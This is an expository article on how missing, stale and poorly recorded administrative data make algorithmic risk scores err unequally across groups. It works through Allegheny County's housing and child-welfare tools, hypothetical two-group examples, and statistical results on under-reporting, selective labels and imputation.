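# Unequal Error from Administrative Records in Algorithmic Risk Assessment

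## How administrative records become risk scores, and where they fail

Algorithmic risk assessment uses a statistical model to estimate how likely a future event is for a particular person. Lenders use it to estimate the chance that a borrower will default, courts to help decide whether to hold a defendant before trial, and welfare agencies to sort reports of child neglect or applications for housing. Many of the models run on administrative data, meaning records kept to run a service (insurance claims, jail bookings, shelter registers) and later reused for prediction.

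Administrative records have gaps and errors. Some people have no file, while others have a long one full of outdated entries. If these faults are more common in one demographic group than in another, risk scores may err more often for that group, or in a different direction.

### One admission, from ward to score

Since August 2020, the Department of Human Services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a tool called the Allegheny Housing Assessment to rank homeless people for supported housing. Suppose a man there has a psychotic episode in March, spends two weeks on a psychiatric ward and applies for housing in the autumn. Several things have to happen before the episode or the hospital stay can affect his score.

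For the county to have a record of a hospital stay, the hospital has to bill a public payer. Most of the county's behavioural health money comes through Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and the county adds some funding for people with little or no insurance, according to its dashboard *Publicly Funded Behavioral Health Services* (2025). If an employer's insurance pays, the county will probably never learn of the stay.

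Someone then has to enter the stay correctly, and the entry has to reach the database. Data errors can affect the score. *Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand* (2023) recounts that Illinois officials blamed an error in the input data when a child welfare model failed to rate two children as high risk. Child welfare records reach Allegheny's database daily and some outside partners' records quarterly, according to *Allegheny County Data Warehouse*, a guide to the data from the poverty research centre J-PAL. Insurance claims lag by several months. If the man had applied in April, his admission might well have been missing from the database.

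The next step is record linkage, which joins files from different sources that belong to the same person. Allegheny's database, the Data Warehouse, has linked clients across county programmes since 2001 without requiring those programmes to share a computer system. Linkage is hard where people have no common identifying number. *Understanding Housing and Homelessness System Access by Linking Administrative Data* (2025) describes this problem in Calgary, Canada, where more than 24 agencies served homeless people in 2024 and analysts have to match files on details such as names and birth dates. A missed match would leave the man's ward stay in a file that nobody connects to him, while a false match would give him a stranger's history. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) was still investing in how its warehouse matches and "un-matches" people.

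A programmer then turns the hospital stay into a predictor, a variable that a model uses as input. It might be a yes/no flag, a count of admissions or the number of days since the last one. This step is easy to overlook, but it causes considerable harm because a blank commonly becomes a zero. A man who was never admitted then gets the same zero as a man whose stay was paid for by a private insurer, took place in another county or was recorded under a misspelt name.

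In the next step, training, software compares the predictors with what later happened to past applicants and chooses the rule that best reproduces those outcomes. The event it tries to reproduce is called the outcome measure. The *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), the county's methodology report, lists four, each covering the twelve months after an assessment: a psychiatric admission that Medicaid paid for, four or more emergency room visits, a booking into the Allegheny County Jail, and any use of a shelter or contact with street outreach. The training data held 18,008 assessments of 13,942 people. For the two health outcomes, the county used only the 13,673 assessments of people on Medicaid in that year, since it could not observe those outcomes for anyone else. This removes many false negatives from the training data, but not all, because someone who leaves Medicaid in the following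 months can still be hospitalized without being counted.

Each of the four models rates the man on a scale that goes up to 20, and the county converts the ratings into points. A rating of 20 for psychiatric admission adds five points, and a rating from 5 to 9 adds one. The homelessness model counts for three times as much. The county then converts the total into a score from 1 to 10. A caseworker who sees a 6 cannot tell from the score whether it reflects what happened in March.

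According to the department's *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), a county coordinator still makes the referral from a ranked list, and staff can raise a case for discussion if the score does not fit what the applicant has told them. This safeguard depends on the applicant having told staff the relevant information.

### Four faults

Four different faults can enter along this path. They need separate names because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

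A record is missing when a person has no file or no usable history, as with a man who arrived from Ohio last month. This is the most visible of the faults because a program can check how much history exists and return no score if there is too little, as Allegheny's housing tool does.

A missing entry read as "no" is harder to catch, because the file exists and looks complete even though it omits an event that happened. How common this is depends on the event, and finding out requires an independent measurement. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) used blood tests from UK Biobank, a large British health study that tested its volunteers at enrolment whether or not a doctor saw any need. Of the people whose values lay in the diabetes range, 19% had no record of a diagnosis or treatment. For anaemia the share was 62%. These figures are not a count of medical errors,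 since a single abnormal value is not a diagnosis and a doctor may reasonably leave a borderline one alone. But a model that treats a missing diagnosis code as "no" counts all of those people as healthy.

A stale entry records something that was once true or alleged, and it still counts after circumstances have changed. Another Allegheny tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, helps hotline staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes predictors that mark whether a member of the household has *ever* been in the county jail or *ever* been eligible for certain public benefits. The jail flag applies regardless of the charge or whether the person was convicted, and the family can do nothing to remove it.

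The last fault is a poor indicator, an entry that is accurate and current but a bad stand-in for the fact that matters. Shelter use, for example, stands in for homelessness but leaves out people who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes this point about Allegheny data, and adds that most homeless people there use a shelter or similar service at some stage, particularly in winter, so the indicator is probably better in Pittsburgh than somewhere warm. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports a similar objection, that presence in a benefits database may indicate poverty more than danger to a child.

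A poor indicator is harder to correct for when it is the outcome measure than when it is a predictor. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that bad predictors are often manageable because, if the outcome measure is sound, a model that takes account of group membership can give drug arrests less weight for the group in which they are less predictive. Errors in the outcome measure can't be corrected this way, because the model reproduces them and any test against the same records scores it as more accurate for doing so.

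### Who is in the database

According to J-PAL, the Allegheny data warehouse covers individuals and families who use services and supports within the county. That makes sense for running services, but it is an odd population for comparing residents' risks because people enter it at very different rates.

Insurance is one reason the records cover some families more fully than others. The ACLU notes that families who get disability-related care privately are probably absent from the behavioural health records, while families on public programmes are recorded each time they enrol. In referrals from 2010 to 2014, 97% of households with a Black member had at least one "ever eligible for benefits" flag, compared with 80% of other households.

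Records also have gaps when people move. The housing tool's jail outcome counts only bookings in Allegheny County's jail, so it misses arrests in other counties. People who move often, as many homeless people do, have histories split across databases that nobody links.

Administrative records can also miss people who don't use services. In 2026 Allegheny County launched a street team for people with severe psychiatric symptoms who are unwilling or unable to use ordinary services. The county's Department of Human Services says that no single referral process can be expected to find them all. Some of the people in most danger may therefore be among those with the fewest records.

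Police create records of people who did not ask for a service. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine two defendants, one Black and one white, who have sold drugs the same number of times and pose the same risk. Black people who commit drug offences are more likely to be arrested for them than white people who do, so the Black defendant probably has more arrests on file and gets a higher score. If police then patrol areas with more recorded crime, they will record more crime there, which reinforces the difference in arrest records.

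Disadvantaged groups do not always have the worse records. In the UK Biobank data, Jeong and colleagues found that existing anaemia was added to the records over five years 11 percentage points more often for the most deprived fifth of participants than for the least deprived fifth, and 14 points more often for non-white than for white participants. Analysts therefore need to check which group has the more complete records in each database.

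### Three ways for data to be missing

Statisticians sort gaps by what causes them, because the cause determines whether anyone can correct for them.

Data are missing completely at random when the gap has nothing to do with the person, as when a server fault deletes one admission in fifty. The analyst loses precision, but comparisons between groups remain valid. Data are missing at random when the chance of a gap depends only on observed data. If one insurer's claims arrive late and every file lists the insurer, an analyst can adjust for the gap. Data are missing not at random when the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, even after accounting for everything observed. For example, some people have psychosis so severe that they avoid clinics and therefore have no diagnosis of it. The analyst cannot determine the size of that gap from the records alone and needs either an outside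 measurement or an assumption.

Gaps in real records tend to depend both on traits visible in the data and on the unrecorded condition itself. Among Biobank participants with blood test results in the diabetes range, the share with a prior record of diabetes ranged from 20% to 98% depending on visible traits such as age and recent contact with a doctor. This variation can in principle be corrected for. But anaemia was also more likely to be recorded the more severe it was. Within five years, a diagnosis or treatment appeared for 23% of the mildest unrecorded cases and 54% of the most severe, and someone working only from the records would not have blood values for people no doctor had tested. Among people living on the street, severity may instead make a record less likely, so no general rule about the direction of the error seems safe.

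### Measuring the errors

Four measures recur in this literature, and the Allegheny housing tool's published figures can illustrate most of them. If a score of 10 counts as a flag, the tool flags about 108 of every 1,000 applicants. About 120 of the 1,000 will have a Medicaid-funded psychiatric admission within a year, including 31 of those flagged.

The tool does not flag 89 of the 120 people with the outcome, a false negative rate of 74%. It flags 77 of the 880 people without the outcome, a false positive rate of about 9%. These rates look poor partly because the county combines four outcomes into one score and the tool flags only about a tenth of applicants.

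The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a model scores a random person with the outcome higher than a random person without it, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The housing score's AUC for psychiatric admission is 0.71, so in 71 of 100 such pairs the person later admitted has the higher score. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model could overstate the risk of everybody in one group by the same amount without changing the AUC within that group.

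A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match observed rates, so that about 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk have the outcome. A model can be calibrated overall but not within a group. Corbett-Davies and Goel plot data from Broward County, Florida, on COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Women with a score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60% of the time. A score that is calibrated within each group can still be unfair. They describe a bank that scores applicants by postcode alone. If Black and white applicants default equally often within each postcode, the scores are calibrated for both groups, but the bank still turns away creditworthy Black applicants who live in postcodes with high default rates.

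All four measures share a weakness here because they count only recorded outcomes. Suppose another 20 of the 1,000 applicants went into hospital without Medicaid paying, and none of them scored 10. The actual false negative rate would be 78% overall and 100% for those 20 people. The published figure would stay at 74% because the 20 would be counted as correct low scores. If most of them belonged to one group, an audit that compared error rates by group could miss the problem.

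### When a high score helps and when it harms

Whether an error hurts depends on what a high score brings. Corbett-Davies and Goel put this as a threshold. Let *r* be the person's true risk. Acting is worthwhile when

*r* ≥ (*b*₀₀ + *c*₁₀) / (*b*₀₀ + *b*₁₁ + *c*₀₁ + *c*₁₀)

where *b*₀₀ is the benefit of leaving alone someone who would have been fine, *b*₁₁ the benefit of acting on someone who would not, *c*₁₀ the cost of acting needlessly and *c*₀₁ the cost of failing to act. For pretrial detention the expression reduces to the cost of detaining someone divided by the value of preventing a crime. If preventing the crime is worth twice what detention costs, the court should detain at a risk of 50% or more. Where needless action costs almost nothing, the threshold drops towards zero.

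Allegheny has tools at both ends of that range, and they use the same data warehouse. The Family Screening Tool can lead to an investigation and eventually to a child's removal. Hello Baby identifies parents of newborns to be offered voluntary support. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a study of how much accuracy different uses of AI need, compares the two. The records behind both are sparse, inconsistent and often out of date. A false positive in Hello Baby leads to an unnecessary offer, and a family the model misses can still get basic services that are open to everyone. In the screening tool, a false positive can break up a family unjustly, and a false negative can leave a child in danger.

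Housing falls somewhere in between. A high score brings help, but there is not enough for everyone who qualifies. In 2019, more than 2,000 eligible households went through assessment and about 800 units became available, according to the county's FAQs. The tool ranks applicants against each other, so an inflated score for one pushes another down the list. An applicant with few records can be scored too low and miss out on housing.

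So a fuller record can help a group or hurt it. Some records, such as a repaid loan, lower a risk score, but welfare and justice databases mostly hold signs of trouble, so a longer file there usually means a higher score. For the man admitted in March, two weeks on the ward may count in his favour when he applies for housing. If he has a daughter and someone reports him to the child neglect hotline, the same stay could raise his screening score. In the version of the screening tool used in 2021, the ACLU found pairs of cases identical in every predictor except whether the alleged perpetrator had any behavioural health history in the county's records. The cases with that history scored up to three points higher on a 20-point scale. Under county policy, a score of 18 for any child in a household with a child under 16 leads to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it. If a private insurer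 had paid for his stay, he would probably have had a weaker claim to housing and a lower chance of being investigated.

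## Theory: what unequal record quality does to predictions

When a private insurer pays for a hospital stay, the stay may not appear in a county's records. If this happens more often in one group than in another, the groups' error rates differ even when their true risks are the same. The following hypothetical example shows how large the difference can be.

### Two groups that differ only in their files

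Two hypothetical groups, A and B, have 1,000 people each. In both, 400 people have a history that raises their risk, such as a past psychiatric admission. The outcome occurs in half of the people with such a history and a tenth of the others, so each group has 200 + 60 = 260 outcomes. The records include 90% of these histories in A and 50% in B, with no false entries.

An agency flags everyone with a recorded history.

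| | Complete files | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 400 | 360 | 200 |
| Flagged people who have the outcome | 200 | 180 | 100 |
| Precision (share of flagged people with the outcome) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of all outcomes found | 77% | 69% | 38% |
| False positive rate | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| True risk of people without an entry | 10% | 12.5% | 20% |

A caseworker who followed up the flags would notice nothing odd, since half of the flagged people in each group turn out to have the outcome. But the rule misses 80 of the 260 outcomes in A and 160 in B. If flagged people receive housing, 160 people in B miss out on a place they would have had in A because B's records are poor, and 80 of them go on to have the outcome.

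The false positive rate is lower in B, where the files are worse. The agency needlessly flags 180 people in A and 100 in B, so B is better off if a flag leads to an investigation.

Corbett-Davies and Goel produced a similar effect with data from Broward County. Their model of violent rearrest had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones, although its AUC was about the same for both (0.76 and 0.75). They then made the scores for Black defendants less informative by giving low-risk and high-risk people their average score. The false positive rate for Black defendants fell, and matched the white rate once their AUC was down to 0.57, barely better than guessing. An auditor who compared only false positive rates could therefore judge a model fair because its data on one group were poor.

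### Correct probabilities, same flags

Now suppose the agency fits one model to both groups without using group membership. Of the 1,440 people with no entry, 240 have the outcome, so the model gives each of them a risk of 16.7%. That is too high for A, where the true figure is 12.5%, and too low for B, where it is 20%.

Adding group membership as a predictor corrects this if the model lets a blank mean different things in each group. People without an entry then get a predicted risk of 12.5% in A and 20% in B, people with one stay at 50%, and the model is calibrated in both groups. Zink and colleagues examine this kind of adjustment for race in medical risk models.

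The flags may not change, though. If the agency flags everyone above 30%, it flags the same 560 people as before and still misses 160 outcomes in B. The 800 people in B without an entry have an average risk of 20%, but 200 of them have a risk of 50% and the other 600 have a risk of 10%. The agency can't use the files or group membership to identify the 200 people at higher risk.

With a threshold between 16.7% and 20%, the new model flags everyone in group B, which identifies every outcome in that group but also produces 740 false positives. Suppose instead that the agency has 760 places to fill. After placing the 560 people with an entry, an agency using the new model would give the remaining 200 places to people in B without an entry, about 40 of whom will have the outcome. Filling those 200 places at random from people without an entry in both groups would reach about 33, so the new model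 offers a small gain.

These results depend on two assumptions. One is that a history's chance of being on file is unrelated to how serious it is. If B's files hold the more serious half of the histories, with a 70% risk, and omit the half with a 30% risk, the flags find 54% of B's outcomes instead of 38%. If the sickest people avoid clinics and the files omit the serious half, the flags find only 23%. The files hold half of the histories in all three cases, so an agency cannot judge how much damage the gaps do from the recording rate alone.

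The other assumption is that the outcome measure is complete. Suppose B's files also miss half of the outcomes, at random. Among the 800 people without an entry, the data now contain 80 outcomes instead of 160. A model that uses group membership gives them a risk of 10%, which is below the 12.5% for A and half the true rate of 20%. The adjustment has moved B's scores in the wrong direction, yet the model would appear perfectly calibrated when checked against the same files.

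### Regression dilution

Many predictors are quantities, such as income or months without a home. Suppose the recorded value is the true value *z* plus a random error *u*, which averages zero and has nothing to do with *z* or the outcome. If the outcome rises by β for each unit of *z*, a regression on the recorded value will estimate a flatter slope:

estimated slope = β × Var(*z*) / (Var(*z*) + Var(*u*))

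Some people with high recorded values have ordinary true values and a large upward error in their records, so a high recorded value predicts the outcome less strongly than a high true value would. Statisticians call this regression dilution.

The slope shrinks more in the group with larger errors. If the true values have a variance of 4 in both groups, and the errors have a variance of 1 in A and 4 in B, the slope falls to 80% of its true size in A and 50% in B. If the groups are equally large and have the same average, a pooled model uses 62% of the true slope for everyone, which is too flat for A and too steep for B.

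Random error also spreads out the recorded values, so extreme values are more common in B. Suppose the values and errors follow normal distributions, β is 1, and the agency flags predictions at least 3 units above the average. With perfect records, it would flag 6.7% of each group. With the pooled model, it flags 1.5% of A and 4.2% of B. With a separate slope for each group, it flags 4.7% of A and 1.7% of B. In this example, using group membership in the model changes who is flagged and reverses which group is flagged more often.

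Measurement errors of equal size can also produce unequal prediction errors. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, give an example in which the outcome equals the true value. One group is twice as large as the other and has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.5, while the smaller group has an average of 4 and a variance of 1. The measurement error has a variance of 1 in both groups. This error shrinks the slope from 1 to 8/11, which pulls predictions towards the overall average of 2. On average, the model's predictions are 0.27 too high for the larger group and 0.55 too low for the smaller group. In general, the gap between the groups' average prediction errors is the lost part of the slope multiplied by the difference between the group averages.

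Adding group membership to the model brings the average error in each group down to zero. In this example, however, the slope drops to 0.4, and two people with the same recorded value of 2.5 get predictions of 1.6 and 3.4 because they belong to different groups. Khani and Liang treat this as a second kind of unfairness, which grows as the first one shrinks. If the two groups later become alike, the error gap in the model without group membership disappears at once, but the model with it keeps the old difference in its weights and adjusts more slowly, so the second kind of unfairness can persist.

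In tests of the theory on three datasets, extra noise widened the gap in errors between groups for school grades and community crime rates, where the groups had different distributions. It did not widen the gap for law students' grades, where the distributions were similar.

All of this assumes that errors raise recorded values as often as they lower them. Some administrative errors do, such as rounding or typing mistakes in an income field, but others go mostly in one direction.

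### Extra entries in one group

When police record one group's minor offences more often than another's, as with the drug arrests that Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss, an entry in that group's records is weaker evidence of risk.

In a variation of the example, the files record all 400 serious histories in each group. In A, they also record minor conduct by 200 other people, which does not raise those people's 10% risk. The same conduct is not recorded in B. Each entry says only "prior arrest", so it does not distinguish minor conduct from serious. The outcome occurs for 37% of the 600 people with an entry in A and 50% of the 400 with an entry in B. A pooled model gives everyone with an entry a risk of 42%.

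If the agency flags people above 40%, the pooled model's false positive rate is 51% in A and 27% in B. A separate model for each group gives people in A with an entry the correct score of 37%. The agency then flags nobody in A and misses all 260 outcomes, because the records don't distinguish the 400 people with a serious history from the 200 with a trivial one. Adding a field for the type of offence would solve this problem. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score in A would not solve it, because people without an entry have a risk of 10% in both groups and their scores need no correction.

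Separate models also need a sound outcome measure. If the measure is rearrest for any offence, the policing that added entries in A will add rearrests there too. Another 80 rearrests for minor conduct among the 600 people would raise their rate to 50%. The model for A would then match the model for B, and using separate models would not correct the error. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore favour predicting arrests for violence, which agree better with what victims and offenders report. This outcome is more trustworthy but narrower.

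### Blanks that look like zeros

Most errors in welfare and health databases are omissions, which appear as zeros. In *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024) analyze the consequences when the rate of omission differs by group. In their model, the outcome is an exact linear function of the true predictors. The file records each true value with a probability *m* that depends on the person's group, and shows 0 otherwise. The analyst cannot tell which zeros are true values and which are omissions, but most methods for missing data require that information.

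Under-reporting flattens the slope, as random error does, but by a different formula. With a single predictor *Z* that has the same distribution in both groups, the slope shrinks by the factor

Var(*Z*) / (E[*Z*²] − *m* E[*Z*]²)

where E means the average and *m* is now the recording rate over both groups. The original groups A and B fit this formula. The variance of a yes/no history that 40% of people have is 0.24, and the overall recording rate is 70%, so the factor is 0.24 / (0.40 − 0.70 × 0.16) = 0.83. A true history adds 40 percentage points of risk. In the pooled model an entry adds 33 points, the difference between 50% and 16.7%, and 33 is 83% of 40.

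When one of several predictors is under-reported, the model shifts weight from it to others that correlate with it, and the shift grows as more entries are missing. If the files omit some psychiatric admissions but record every emergency room visit, the model will give visits part of the weight that belongs to admissions.

The effect of missing entries on selection depends on how widely the predictions spread. A model under-selects a group if it picks fewer of its members than it would with complete records, and over-selects it if it picks more. When a person's entry is missing, the model predicts from the other predictors alone. These predictions usually fall closer to the average, so fewer of them pass a high threshold, and the model under-selects the group with more missing entries.

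The opposite can happen when two predictors with positive weights are negatively correlated. Suppose a fitted model gives two predictors a weight of 1 each, and both have a variance of 1. If their correlation is 0.3, predictions from complete entries have a variance of 2.6, compared with 1 when the first entry is missing. If the correlation is −0.6, complete entries give a variance of only 0.8, and the model over-selects the group with more missing entries. Akpinar and colleagues mention visits to a paediatrician and visits to a doctor for adults as an example. Both can indicate poor health, but few people have many of both.

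The proofs of these selection results need strong assumptions. They require that only one predictor is under-reported and that the others do not correlate with one another. They also require that the predictors follow a joint normal distribution, that this distribution is the same in both groups, and that the chance of losing a value does not depend on the value. The least realistic assumption is probably that the groups have the same distribution, since people on public insurance differ from other people in much more than their records.

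Akpinar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments in which the groups differ. They used census records of 195,665 Californians and the COMPAS data on 7,214 defendants, and replaced the real outcomes with ones that followed a linear rule. Then they set between 0% and 90% of one predictor's values to zero in one group at a time. Losing values for education or working hours led the model to under-select whichever group lost them. Losing prior offences in the COMPAS data had the same effect, but this benefited the affected group because selection meant being labelled high-risk.

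A third test used real outcomes for 39,365 births in a US county. The model predicted which children would enter foster care within three years, much as Allegheny's Hello Baby model does. When the researchers set the behavioural health entries to zero for all mothers outside Medicaid, the model selected Medicaid families about 10% more often than it did with the original data. Part of the increase fell on Black families, who were more often on Medicaid. The real effect of under-reporting could be larger, since the county's records were probably already missing many privately paid treatments. In a voluntary programme such as Hello Baby, the additional families selected would be offered support.

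### Corrections for lost entries

The obvious repairs did badly in these experiments. Dropping the faulty predictor removed the under-reporting but also real differences between people. In the birth data, dropping behavioural health reversed the disparity between Medicaid and other families, and it raised the selection of Black families when the model picked fewer than about 7% of all families. Multiple imputation, which fills gaps with plausible values, had to treat every zero as a possible gap. Many people in the COMPAS data truly have no prior offences, and the method assigned prior offences to them.

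Another repair was to train only on people with a non-zero entry. This recovered the true weights but increased the disparity. Entries were still missing from the files of the people being scored, and a model with the true weights relies heavily on those entries. The model trained on faulty data relied on them less because it had shifted some weight to other predictors.

Akpinar and colleagues propose correcting the training and the scoring separately. For training, they change the loss, which is the penalty for a wrong prediction that the software tries to minimise:

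corrected loss = (1/*m*) × loss on the file as it stands − ((1 − *m*)/*m*) × loss on the same file with the entry set to zero

In group B, where *m* is 0.5, each person with a recorded history gets a weight of 2, and a copy of that person without the history gets a weight of −1. This raises the number of histories from 200 to the true 400. Subtracting the 200 copies reduces the number of blanks from 800 to the true 600, and the outcomes among them from 160 to the true 60.

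For scoring, the correction replaces each zero with the average true value among people in the group who have a zero. That average is 200/800 = 0.25 in B and 40/640 = 0.0625 in A. A person with a zero in B then gets a risk of 10% plus a quarter of 40 points, or 20%, and a person with a zero in A gets 12.5%. Adding group membership gave the same probabilities, so in this simple case the correction also cannot find the 200 people in B whose histories are missing. It gives people with identical files different scores because of their group, which the law may not allow in some settings.

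The correction can use more information when there are more predictors. On the COMPAS data, it reduced the disparity considerably, and the corrected model fitted slightly better than the one trained on the faulty data. But the outcomes in that test were constructed to be linear, and values went missing at random within each group. Akpinar and colleagues leave open how the method would perform in a real agency.

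The correction depends on *m*, which the agency seldom knows. An outside source such as private insurance claims could supply it. Otherwise, Akpinar and colleagues estimate it from the files. They fit a model that predicts who has an entry from the other predictors and the outcome, then average its predictions over people who have one. This works only if values go missing at random within each group and the other data show almost with certainty who has a history. In group B, where the outcome is the only other information, the estimate is 26% when the true value is 50%, so an agency that used it would overcorrect badly.

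### People who are missing because of an earlier decision

Everyone in groups A and B has a file, even if it is incomplete. In other data, some people are missing entirely because an earlier decision determined whose outcomes could be observed. For example, a lender finds out whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2020) studies such cases with causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects.

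An auditor wants to know how often a model errs among all applicants in a group who have a given outcome, but can measure this only among those the lender approved. The two error rates are equal if, among people with the same group and outcome, the model's prediction is independent of the lender's earlier decision. This will rarely be true, because the earlier decision and the new model usually draw on the same predictors.

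Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants would default. The bank refused 400 applicants, including 120 of the 200, and its data show repayment outcomes only for the 600 it approved. A new model flags 40 of the 80 defaulters who were approved and 108 of the 120 who were refused, because the refused applicants looked riskier. Its false negative rate is 50% in the bank's data but 26% among all applicants. Of the people who would repay, the model flags 52 of the 520 approved and 196 of the 280 refused, so its false positive rate is 10% in the bank's data but 31% among all applicants. Ten million records from the same bank would give the same 50% and 10%, with narrower margins of error.

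The size of the distortion depends on how many people the bank refused and which ones, so it can differ between groups. An algorithm that equalises the measured rates may leave the real rates unequal. Goel and colleagues cite an example by Kallus and Zhou, who applied a classifier built to treat groups equally in data on New York police stops to the city's general population. It targeted up to 20% of innocent white Hispanic people and 14% to 15% of innocent Black people, compared with 11% of innocent white non-Hispanic people.

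Goel and colleagues ran tests on the COMPAS data and a census dataset about income. They deleted training records of people with a low predicted chance of the favourable outcome, trained several fairness algorithms on the rest, and tested them on everyone. On the COMPAS data, an algorithm meant to equalise false negative rates left a gap in those rates of 0.6 percentage points in the records it had trained on and 9.9 points in the full test set. The researchers chose what to delete, so the tests show that the failure can be large but not how large it is in practice.

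Even when outcomes are missing for refused applicants, an analyst can sometimes estimate the risk of people with given predictors and group membership. This is possible if an algorithm made the earlier decisions using only recorded predictors, because the analyst can then use the outcomes of approved applicants to estimate the risk of refused applicants with the same file. The algorithm must also have approved some people with each combination of predictors and group membership. If it refused everyone under a certain income, the data contain no repayments or defaults for them, and the analyst has to extrapolate.

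The risk may be impossible to recover if a person made the decisions. A judge may release a defendant partly because his family came to court, and not record that reason. If family support also makes reoffending less likely, released defendants are safer than detained ones with identical files, and more data on released defendants will not reveal the difference. This remains true if the judge has an algorithm's advice. Without outside data, the mix of all applicants cannot be recovered whoever made the decisions, so a fairness method that needs that mix will fail.

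A similar condition applies to the two health models in Allegheny's housing tool, which the county trained only on people with Medicaid. Their estimated risks should hold for other applicants if enrolment in Medicaid depends only on things recorded in the county's database, but may not if it also depends on something unrecorded that affects health, such as whether a person is well enough to complete the forms.

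The conclusions also depend on using the right causal graph. Goel and colleagues mostly assume that the predictors cause the outcome. When the outcome causes the predictors, as when skill determines test scores, some quantities can no longer be estimated safely. An agency cannot tell from its data which direction applies, so it has to know how the records arose. It can make the analysis easier by keeping the files of people it turned down and recording what its staff took into account.

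### Bias, variance and noise

An agency that finds unequal errors has to decide what to spend money on. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's average error into three parts, so that the gap between two groups is

| (noise₀ − noise₁) + (bias₀ − bias₁) + (variance₀ − variance₁) |

Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible use of the available predictors. Random errors in recorded values add to noise but are not the same thing. Bias is the extra error from a model that is systematically wrong, for example one that fits a straight line to a curved relationship. Variance is the extra error from training on one particular sample rather than another.

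A more flexible model can reduce bias, and more training records can reduce variance, but only new predictors can reduce noise. If noise differs between two groups, a model without new information can equalise their errors only by predicting less accurately than it could for some people.

Error here is the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), and for groups A and B it can be split into noise and bias. The noise would be 0.154 in both groups with complete files, but with the actual files it is 0.160 in A and 0.178 in B. The pooled model adds a bias of about 0.001 in each group because it gives all blanks the same risk. Adding group membership removes that bias but doesn't change the noise. The gap in error between the groups widens slightly, from 0.0178 to 0.0180. Without better records, the agency could close the gap only by making its predictions for A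 worse.

Chen and colleagues tried the approach on census data, predicting which of 32,561 people earned more than $50,000. The model missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training records cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%, so much of the gap was due to variance. By extrapolating, they estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. The gap was largest among managers and executives, where the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. A more detailed job category might help there, since the existing predictors seem to explain men's pay better than women's.

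They also predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, using clinical notes. White patients were by far the largest group, but the model was not most accurate for them, so sample size cannot fully explain the differences in accuracy. Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates, 10.9% and 10.3%, yet the model's error rates for them were very different. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. A hospital can use comparisons like these to decide where to look for additional predictors. Lazar Reich studies the related question of when an agency should gather more information about the people it knows least about.

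Noise is hard to separate from bias in practice. No method can estimate noise reliably without assumptions about the data, and in the census example different methods gave quite different ranges. Variance is easier to estimate, because an analyst can retrain the model on many subsamples and measure how much the predictions change.

Chen and colleagues also leave faulty outcome measures outside their analysis, which matters for administrative data. If group B's files miss half of its outcomes as well as half of its histories, the measured noise in B drops from 0.178 to 0.110, below the 0.160 in A. The group with the worst records would then look like the easiest to predict, and an agency that relied on these figures would spend its money on better data about group A.

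## Experiments that delete, distort or fill in data

An agency with faulty files usually can't tell how much harm the faults do, because it has no better files to compare them with. Researchers get around this by starting with data they treat as complete and deleting or altering entries for one group in a copy. They then train a model on each version and compare the errors. Akpinar and colleagues, for example, set some Californians' education to zero. The researchers know the original values in these experiments, but they also choose which entries to change and how, and gaps in real records may follow a different pattern.

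### Ways to handle a blank

Most of these experiments concern gaps that an analyst can see, such as an empty income field. Many common models can't run on an empty field, so the analyst has to deal with it first.

Suppose a lender has one predictor, whether an applicant has a steady job. Of the people with a steady job, 10% default, compared with 40% of those without one. Groups C and D each have 1,000 applicants, and 800 people in C and 400 in D have a steady job. The job field is blank for 100 people in C and 400 in D. In the random case, the blanks are distributed at random within each group. In the selective case, only people without a steady job leave the field blank.

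The table gives the predicted risk for applicants with a blank.

| | C, random | D, random | C, selective | D, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True average risk | 16% | 28% | 40% | 40% |
| Drop incomplete rows | no score | no score | no score | no score |
| Fill in the overall average | 21% | 21% | 16% | 16% |
| Fill in each group's average | 16% | 28% | 13% | 20% |
| Add a "missing" indicator | 26% | 26% | 40% | 40% |
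| Tree with one split | 33% | 33% | 40% | 40% |

Dropping incomplete rows leaves 100 people in C and 400 in D without a score. It also cuts D's share of the training data from 50% to 40%. In the selective case, the remaining rows also understate D's default rate, at 20% instead of 28%.

Imputation means filling in missing values. The simplest version, mean imputation, uses the average of the recorded values. In the random case, 64% of the recorded applicants have a steady job, so everyone with a blank counts as 64% employed and gets a risk of 21%, which is too high for C and too low for D. Model-based imputation predicts the missing value from the rest of the applicant's file, for example by copying the value from the most similar complete files. Here the only other information is group membership, so it fills in each group's average. This works in the random case but not in the selective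 one.

A missing indicator is an extra predictor that marks whether a value is blank. It lets the model estimate how often people with blanks default, which in the random case is 128 out of 500. Some decision trees, which sort people by a series of yes/no questions, do something similar by sending blanks down whichever branch fits the training data better. With only one question, the tree in the example groups people with blanks with the applicants who have no steady job. A second question could separate the two groups and lower the predicted risk for people with blanks to 26%.

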